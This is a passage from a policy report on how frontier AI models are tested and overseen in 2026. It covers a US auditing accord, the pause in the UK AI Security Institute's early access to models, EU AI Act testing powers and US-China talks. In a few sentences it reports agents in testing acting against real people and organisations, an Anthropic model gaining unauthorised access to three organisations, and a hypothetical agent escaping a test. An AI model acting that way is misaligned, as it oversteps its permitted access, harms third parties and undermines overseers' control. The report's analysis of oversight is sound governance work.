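| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement on the pledges of 2023 and 2024, many of which outsiders could not check. By New Year's Day, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But most of the commitments are only to begin something, so a company can meet the December deadlines with a new team, a signed contract and a published plan, without changing how it tests or releases models. Each company has promised only to "aim" for the board meeting. The framework sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and does not establish whether anyone outside the company will see what they find.

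The order of the dates is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due. The auditor could use that month to study the company and perhaps to improve the standards. But the standards are internal, so the auditor may end up checking the company against its own rules. Those rules could be as vague as the safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul, and a company with lax standards could pass its audit more easily than one with strict standards.

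### Hired auditors and government testers

A government tester such as CAISSI measures what a model can do, for example by seeing whether it can break into a simulated network. An external auditor, as the accord seems to use the word, would check whether a company has the controls it claims to have and whether staff follow them. If a company promised to monitor every test that had internet access, an auditor could read the logs and interview the engineers to find out whether it did, which a tester might never learn.

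Auditors may therefore see more of a company than government testers usually do. They could stay for months, rather than a few weeks before a release, and examine models that the company uses internally and never sells. Much of the trouble in the summer of 2026 happened during testing, before or apart from any public release. A framework limited to testing models shortly before they reach outsiders would come too late to prevent such incidents.

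Who pays the testers also matters. The companies will hire the auditors and presumably pay them, and a company can usually replace an auditor it dislikes. An auditor hoping for another contract therefore has a reason to understate a serious failing. Even an honest auditor may be influenced by this, because many judgements about safety are close calls. A government tester's salary doesn't depend on the company, although the tester may still go easy on it to keep voluntary access or because superiors want good news.

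The government tester also has knowledge that a private auditor probably lacks. NSA staff know how foreign governments attack networks, and scientists at government laboratories know which steps in building a weapon are hardest. Most private firms couldn't lawfully see that information. An auditor might be able to confirm that a company ran its biological tests correctly, but not whether it chose the right tests.

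Investors rely on audits of company accounts, which can be useful even though the companies pay the auditors. But financial auditing has safeguards that the accord lacks. Accounting standards come from outside the company, American regulators inspect the auditors of listed companies, and investors can sue over false statements. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved its accounts. Congress then strengthened these protections because it no longer trusted auditors to police themselves.

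The Force may try to supply some of this. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar body for American stockbrokers. That body can fine its members and expel them from the business, but its power depends on a law requiring brokers to join. Without such a law, an AI organisation could still write common standards and keep a list of approved auditors, which would at least stop each company from assessing itself, but Microsoft and Amazon could decline to join.

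## The interruption of British access in autumn 2026

Britain's early access to American models turned out to depend on the American government as well as the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. UK AISI had no legal means of resisting, but the White House reportedly dropped the request in October after British lobbying.

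### The order of events

On 1 September, before the request became public, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and gave it only to approved American organisations. About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received it. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. The Cabinet Office said that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which did not make clear whether the institute had the model.

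OpenAI was still cooperating at that point. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the same week that OpenAI released it.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York the same day. On 24 September, Politico reported the White House's request. Politico's sources were a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

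Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

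Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Neither government has published the date of the request or of its withdrawal. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the Telegraph's story. The reversal allowed companies to share their models again but did not require them to. UK AISI had early access again by 10 November, when it began testing GPT-6.2 Astra.

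### Which models Britain missed

| Model | Launch | What is known about British testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, for selected American organisations | UK AISI did not receive it before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | UK AISI tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Anthropic reportedly did not submit it |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | OpenAI may have withheld them |
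| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November | UK AISI tested it before release |

The evidence of an interruption is firm only for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to American organisations, and UK AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The evidence is less clear for the models launched on 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts that launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI confirmed this.

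It is also unclear whether the interruption affected Google DeepMind. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic, while Butcher, citing the Telegraph, included Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models Britain could test again. None of these reports names a Google model that UK AISI did not get to test.

### Did Anthropic refuse or comply?

Early reports presented the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's decision. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) wrote that the company had declined to submit the model, and described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Butcher writes instead that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 after the White House told companies to stop sharing.

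Butcher's version could be right even though Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, because the White House may have made the request well before Politico found out about it. The senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", and Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating with the American government to extend access to international partners. Anthropic was probably already following the government's wishes at the start of September, though neither has said when the government first asked.

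GPT-6 Astra is harder to fit into this account. If the policy covered every new frontier model, UK AISI should have had to wait for Astra too. American agencies may have finished testing it sooner, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

By September, Anthropic and OpenAI both had recent reasons to think that refusing a White House request would harm them. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases but went along with it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models early, as Constantin (2026) reports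 in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

### The American reasons

The official gave Politico two reasons: the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and the developers were American.

The security argument makes some sense for a model like Mythos 5.1. Whoever first uses a model that is good at finding software flaws can repair their own systems first, and every extra user adds some risk of a leak or an accident. UK AISI had an accident in July, when agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations, although the official did not cite this as a reason.

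Letting UK AISI test a model adds little to the risk that the model will be stolen. The institute normally uses closed models through the company's own interface, so it has no weights for a spy to steal. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, the government should worry first about the companies' security.

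The argument is weaker still for models that a company is about to sell. Keeping such a model from British testers protects American systems for a few days at most, after which anyone with an account, including attackers, can use it.

The other reason is about jurisdiction. Meta made a similar point to Britain in 2024, and it fits the Bletchley statement on testing. This may justify letting American agencies start first, but it doesn't explain why Britain should have to wait until they finish. The two countries' institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 side by side in 2024 without any reported harm to American security.

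### What British access rested on

The British government had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that recorded what both sides intended to do but were not legally binding. If a company changed its mind, the government could complain but could not take it to court. The American government was not a party to any of the memoranda, so it did not break any promise in them by asking the companies to stop giving Britain access.

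UK AISI has no statutory power to require access to models, so it had relied on being useful to developers. Its tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities, which companies would rather learn about from a tester than from an attacker. This gives developers a reason to keep cooperating and probably helped to restore access quickly. The arrangement benefits the companies and Britain, but it offers much less to the White House, which has its own testers and thinks they should test models first.

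### The cost of waiting

Companies often give outside testers only a few days, so even a short delay can use up most of the time. If Britain has to wait for the American review to finish, its own time is whatever remains before release:

British testing time = days from handover to release − days of American review

Suppose a company has a model ready 14 days before release and the American review takes 10 days. UK AISI gets the remaining four. If the review takes all 14, UK AISI gets none unless the company postpones the release, which could cost it sales. If both governments start on the first day, each can have the full 14 days.

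Extra computers can't fully make up for the lost days. A typical run of GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range took nearly two days. The institute can run many attempts at once, but elicitation has to proceed in rounds because staff need the results of one set of attempts to improve the next. With runs of that length, 14 days allow at most seven rounds and four days allow two.

A tester who misses the chance to test a model before its release can still test it afterwards, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. But the safeguards on an ordinary customer's account hinder testing, and the developer can no longer act on findings before the public has the model. UK AISI could not use an ordinary account to test Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only through restricted programmes.

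The interruption probably did little direct harm. It was short, UK AISI had paused its riskiest hacking tests until 1 October anyway, and no one has reported a danger that British testers would have caught. It may disrupt planning more, since UK AISI prepares for a model in advance and now has to allow for the possibility that it won't come.

### Would a British law have helped?

Britain was already considering several pieces of legislation that autumn, but they would have done little about access. Narayan planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would tighten the duty of companies running critical national infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The government would learn more about attacks on a power station or a water company, but the amendments would not require AI developers to submit models for testing.

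The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a more radical measure, the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain, and ministers would have to keep watch on systems that might lead to it and limit them. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support. Even if this one passed, it would not directly affect what Anthropic and OpenAI build in the United States.

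In January 2025 the government promised to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, which would make the institute harder to abolish but would not protect its access to models.

A law to solve the problem would have to attach a condition to something companies want, most obviously access to the British market. Parliament could bar developers from offering a frontier model in Britain until UK AISI had had access to it for, say, ten days. The European Union already has legal powers over developers that sell in its market.

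A British law requiring early access would not have worked for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering it in Britain. It would have covered Opus 5.5 and the two new GPT-6 models, but their developers would have faced a conflicting American request not to provide that access. They would probably have complied with the White House's request and launched late in Britain, so British businesses would have had to wait for the models while attackers elsewhere were already using them. If the Commerce Department had replaced the request with a binding export order, the companies would have had no lawful way to give UK AISI the models.

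The law would be more useful against a company that chooses to withhold or delay access. As far as anyone has reported, no foreign government caused the 2024 gaps in access or Google's late submission of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a legal deadline might well have changed what those companies did.

### The argument that compulsion would cost cooperation

UK AISI depends on help that is hard to require by law, such as the weekly meetings and special configurations that OpenAI provided in 2025. A company acting under a legal order might hand over only what the order listed and refer every other question to its lawyers. Testers also cannot demand an internal document or prototype that they have never heard of, whereas an engineer may mention it in a cooperative relationship.

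The institute has to protect this relationship while British politicians call for tougher rules. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path".

The interruption in autumn 2026 weakens the argument, though. Britain had avoided compulsion for three years, partly to keep the companies' goodwill, and lost access anyway. That goodwill may have helped to restore access.

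The argument is also much stronger against a broad law than against a narrow one. Parliament could require only advance notice of a release and a basic level of access for a fixed number of days, and leave special configurations, internal documents and weekly meetings voluntary. Some companies would do the minimum, but others would still want deeper testing so that they could learn about their flaws before attackers did. A narrow law therefore seems worth having as protection against reluctant companies, though it would do little if the White House opposed access.

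### An agreement with Washington

Because the American government was the obstacle, the most direct remedy would be an agreement with it. The two countries could agree that UK AISI may start testing on the same day as the American agencies, or that Britain counts as a trusted partner under the American testing framework.

The companies would have reason to support parallel testing. If each government needs ten days, testing in parallel takes ten days instead of 20. The institutes could also check each other's surprising results before release, as they did with the 2024 tests.

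Making the agreement last would be difficult. The two governments' memorandum of April 2024 didn't stop the White House from putting Britain at the back of the queue, and another non-binding text could fail the same way. A treaty would be harder to abandon but would take much longer to negotiate, and it is unclear whether this administration would want one.

Nuclear cooperation is a discouraging precedent. In 1946 Congress ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, although British scientists had helped to build the first bomb. The two governments restored it by treaty only in 1958, after Britain had developed its own hydrogen bomb. Britain controls no comparable frontier AI developer, but it can test models. CAISSI's budget is much smaller than UK AISI's, so the American government could gain a good deal from British test results.

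An agreement of this kind might also make British ministers more cautious. Narayan was due to argue in a speech on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. Trump prefers to let them largely regulate themselves. If Washington can close off British access whenever it likes, a future minister may hesitate to give such a speech.

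### Standards and assurance

Another response is to make UK AISI less dependent on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to increase its support for AI assurance, independent checks that a system meets stated requirements. Britain already has an assurance industry, with about 12,500 jobs by the government's count.

In their plan, UK AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in sensitive places such as critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing and certification bodies, could then certify firms that meet them. Inspect, the institute's free testing software, would give those firms a common set of tools. A water company buying an AI system could choose an accredited British tester without judging the tester's competence itself.

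UK AISI proposed its own agenda for standards on 12 October. Common standards could indirectly improve testers' access to models. A standard could specify what a tester needs, such as a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to run it. Large customers, such as banks or hospital systems, could then make providing this access a condition of purchase, which might persuade a developer that had ignored a government institute.

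The main strength of this approach is that the White House can't easily stop a British firm from testing a product already on sale in Britain. But the checks would come too late to warn anyone before release, and an accredited firm would have no more right to an unreleased model than UK AISI has.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also suggest research that depends less on privileged access. One subject is verification, or checking whether a company or country is keeping an agreement about AI. Another is how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think Britain could act as an honest broker in these areas because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers.

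These projects are sensible, but they would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit and would compete for the same technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching those staff and note that doing less testing before release would free some of them. Cutting that testing would be a loss, however, because few other organisations can do it, whereas many can write standards.

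### Canada and the other middle powers

Britain could also work more closely with other middle powers, countries that have some influence over AI but are not home to the leading developers. On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security that dates from May 2024.

The Cabinet Office statement commits the two countries to work on compatible standards and to hold regular exchanges about new capabilities, risks and testing methods. It commits them only to exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. It doesn't mention access to companies' models.

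The partnership could still reduce the effects of a future interruption. If Canada had a model that Britain lacked, the Canadian institute could share its findings with Britain, provided its agreement with the developer allowed this. But the White House's stated policy was to review models before companies shared them with partners, so a request like September's would probably affect Canada as well. The two governments also plan to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. These channels would not be independent of Washington, because the Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that includes the United States.

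A group of middle powers would have more leverage if it acted as a single market. A company might accept a late launch in Britain alone, but it would be more reluctant to accept one in Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea together. Each country would need a similar law and the will to enforce it despite American pressure, and the agreement with Canada falls far short of that.

On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of major economies, to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that UK AISI supported the case for urgency by warning that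 current safety methods have "significant limitations".

The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block a text it disliked. A principle about human control would probably be easier to agree on than a rule about who may test a model before its release, but such a principle would leave UK AISI with the same non-binding memoranda it had in September.

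## The European Union's power to compel evaluation

The European Union is the main exception to voluntary access, while Britain has only discussed legislating. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to open a model for testing and to fine it for refusing. This power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law on many uses of AI, and the Commission's AI Office exercises it. By early December 2026 the Office had sent questions to more than 30 companies but had not announced a compulsory test of any model.

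### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm that could spread across the EU because of what a model can do or how widely people use it. According to activemind.legal's *Article 51*, a model gets this status if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

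A common estimate of the computation used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, the model that three institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Llama 3.1 was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, but it is now far behind the best models. The threshold therefore covers many models that are no longer at the frontier. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can change the threshold. The threshold could also miss a small, efficiently trained model that is good at hacking, which is the more dangerous mistake. The Commission would then have to notice the model and designate it as posing systemic risk.

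A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the rules reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the developer must also evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers of models already on the market by that date, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

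### From a request to a fine

The European Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request the documents a developer must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. The request must give a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office the power to test a model. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then test a model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. It can run the tests itself or appoint independent experts, and it can request access through an interface or "further appropriate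 technical means and tools, including source code".

That phrase was open to dispute, so the Commission adopted more detailed rules in July. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that access may extend to the model's weights, the computers that run it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be and make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. In 2023, Britain failed to get weights, and the companies' agreement not to log its tests was voluntary.

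Employee-level access also partly answers the objection that testers can't demand a tool they have never heard of, since the Commission can ask for whatever the staff have. The Commission would still need engineers to explain how the tools work.

If a test raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the European Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. A company can offer its own remedy during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make that offer binding.

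The maximum fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, is

3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for this offence, but the current text has no such tier. Since 3% of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue, a company expecting to lose more than that from a delayed release might prefer the fine. The power to keep a model off the market is therefore probably the stronger threat.

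Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the four articles above unchanged. The law, published on EUR-Lex, also gives the Office new powers over AI systems (products such as chatbots) when the same company makes the system and the underlying model. Officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These inspections enforce the rules for products, so the Office cannot use them simply to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

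### The Code of Practice and outside evaluators

The Act says little about how a developer should test a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties still apply to developers that don't sign. They must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, as activemind.legal's *Article 55* explains.

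The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories decide in advance how much of each risk is acceptable and promise not to release a model that exceeds those levels. They send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if they have acted in good faith and supplied an interim report. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days.

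The chapter also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own staff. It suggests that at least 20 business days would be adequate for most evaluations, which is far more than the few days that UK AISI has sometimes had. But there are two exceptions:

- The company can skip outside testing for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full assessment.
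- It can also go without if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are reasonable. Retesting a slightly altered model from scratch would waste scarce specialists' time, and a company can't hire qualified evaluators if there are none. But the company makes the first judgement about whether its model is similar enough, and the exception for a lack of evaluators is most likely to apply when a danger is new and few people know how to test for it. The Office was also still working out what qualifications evaluators should have, according to a European Commission call for workshop participants.

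Under the Code, the developer chooses these evaluators and presumably pays them, much as American companies will choose their auditors under the September accord. Under Article 92, the Commission chooses the experts, and the developer can object only that an expert lacks the required independence or skill.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and in May 2026 Christoph still counted it as the most prominent company that had not signed. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025. According to Christoph, the Commission states in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that other companies should expect more requests for information.

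### What the Office has done since August

The Office had talked to developers for a year before its powers took effect. The European Commission describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and says it may use its legal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. It was therefore unlikely to start by forcing a developer to give access to a model for testing.

On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The lawyer Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests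 for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

After the hacking incidents of July, a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told developers on 11 September to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. These concerned the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the Office found them insufficient. It is unclear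 whether the requests were among those made in August or came later.

| Power | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requesting information | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Testing a model | None announced |
| Requiring safeguards, withdrawal or recall | A public warning, but no order announced |
| Fining a developer | None announced |

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a request for information is the natural place to start. If the answers are also insufficient, the Office will have one of the two grounds for testing the models. So far, the EU has used its legal powers only to request information about models, while UK AISI has been testing them without such powers.

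Staffing is one reason to expect a slow start. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, compared with more than 100 technical staff at UK AISI. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030. The Digital Omnibus promises the Office "adequate resources", but subject to the normal budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff. The Office has also sought outside help through a call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, one part of which covers testing agents, according to a European Commission list of questions and answers. Such contracts could add expertise fairly quickly, but officials must still decide what to test and judge the results.

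It is also uncertain how quickly the Office learns of incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

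### Tests inside the company and models kept out of Europe

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the July incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use.

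The Commission's case is stronger for a model already on sale in Europe, because its developer has continuing duties. A broad reading of the exclusion would have an awkward result for unreleased models. If an agent escaped from a test and attacked a European company, the Office could do nothing under these rules until the developer decided to sell the model. A court may eventually have to settle the point.

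Many of the Act's duties also depend on a model being on the European market, so a developer can avoid them by not releasing it there. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not allow people or companies based in the EU to use the models. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations. The Office has not announced any action over models released late in Europe or not at all. In September the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

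Keeping a model out of Europe leaves European defenders without it but doesn't stop attackers elsewhere from using it. The Commission can order a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies would remain usable, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

### Objections to the European approach

Critics say there are too few specialists for the testing power to work. Christoph thinks the pool of qualified independent evaluators is even smaller than the Office's own staff. The most experienced outside testers have usually worked for the developers, which makes them less independent. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, proposed a compromise on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Under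 this proposal, engineers could move straight from a developer to evaluating models until August 2028, provided they cut their current ties. Stricter rules on past ties would apply after that.

The final rules are looser than Uuk wanted. The Commission must consider an expert's dealings with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but they do not automatically disqualify the expert. The Commission did add a duty to declare interests, which Uuk had asked for. It can also keep a standing list of approved experts so it doesn't have to run a new selection each time. This should make hiring faster, but it won't increase the number of trained evaluators.

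Another objection is that the procedure is too slow for the technology. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, can ask to see the file, and can go to court afterwards. The Commission has been slow with online platforms too. It opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a fine that took two years would concern a model that few people still used.

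This objection is much stronger against fines than against tests. The Commission can request information and evaluate a model before it opens any proceedings. If it is investigating a systemic risk, it does not have to show first that the developer's documents are insufficient. In an emergency it can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the law. A capable and determined Office could therefore act within weeks. The current Office has not announced an attempt, so it is unknown whether it can.

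The Act's most serious gap is that it gives the Office no routine right to test every frontier model before release. The Office must choose a particular model, have a ground for evaluating it and consult the Board, and the Act's exclusion for development may prevent it from acting before a model reaches the market. Voluntary arrangements have often done better at securing tests before release. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, while the Code entitles the AI Office only to a report on a new model.

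Defenders can reply that the law divides the work sensibly. Developers and their outside evaluators test every new model, and the Office steps in when something looks wrong. Many regulators work this way, and a unit of 36 people could hardly test everything itself. But this defense holds only if the outside evaluations are good, and the Code's exceptions let a company release a model without one. A duty to give the Office a short period of access before each release would close this gap, but the Office would need more testers and the law would probably have to change.

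Uuk also criticised the draft for not requiring the Commission to publish the findings of its evaluations. The final rules don't require this either, although the Commission could publish a redacted summary. The public might therefore learn less from a compulsory European test than from a voluntary British one. The rules also set no minimum length for a test. This is a smaller fault because the Commission can set the period itself, whereas a tester who relies on voluntary access has to accept the time the developer offers.

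### American state laws

California and New York have also legislated on frontier models, but their laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. Such laws would have helped in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they do not give a state the power to test a model itself. If California doubted a company's published score, it could investigate whether the company had lied, but could not use SB 53 to demand the model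 and rerun the test.

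## The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China have held occasional talks about AI since 2024, but neither is likely to let the other's officials test an unreleased model. The European Union can demand access to a model because its developer wants to sell in Europe, but the United States and China have little comparable leverage over each other's developers.

The United States and China held their first official meeting on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold it. The American delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

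The most specific result of that period came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It was easy to agree on because neither had said it wanted a machine to make that decision. The commitment included no way to check compliance.

### Talks resume in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Anthropic had announced its Mythos Preview model the month before, and the model's hacking ability had worried officials in both countries, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Two months after the summit, the governments had announced few details of the talks.

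The next step came in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The AI discussions were part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the discussions the two countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting Geneva.

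Diplomats and security officials handled the Geneva talks, whereas Bessent and He are economic officials. It helps that they have their leaders' attention and already meet regularly. But either side could use AI as leverage in disputes over tariffs and computer chips, and a breakdown in the trade talks could interrupt the AI talks.

On 24 September, hours before he and Xi spoke at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi then said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The next day the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel, an agreed line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident.

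### Comparing the statements

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) came out late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, which are almost identical. The accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
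|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology (September) | "Super intelligence" | "AI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue (September) | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange (September) | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one | The same |
| Human control (November) | Bessent: a human must be involved in any major military operation | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |
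| Rules and coordination (November) | Trump opposed global regulation | Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks |

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the State Council's statement and the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting used "AI".

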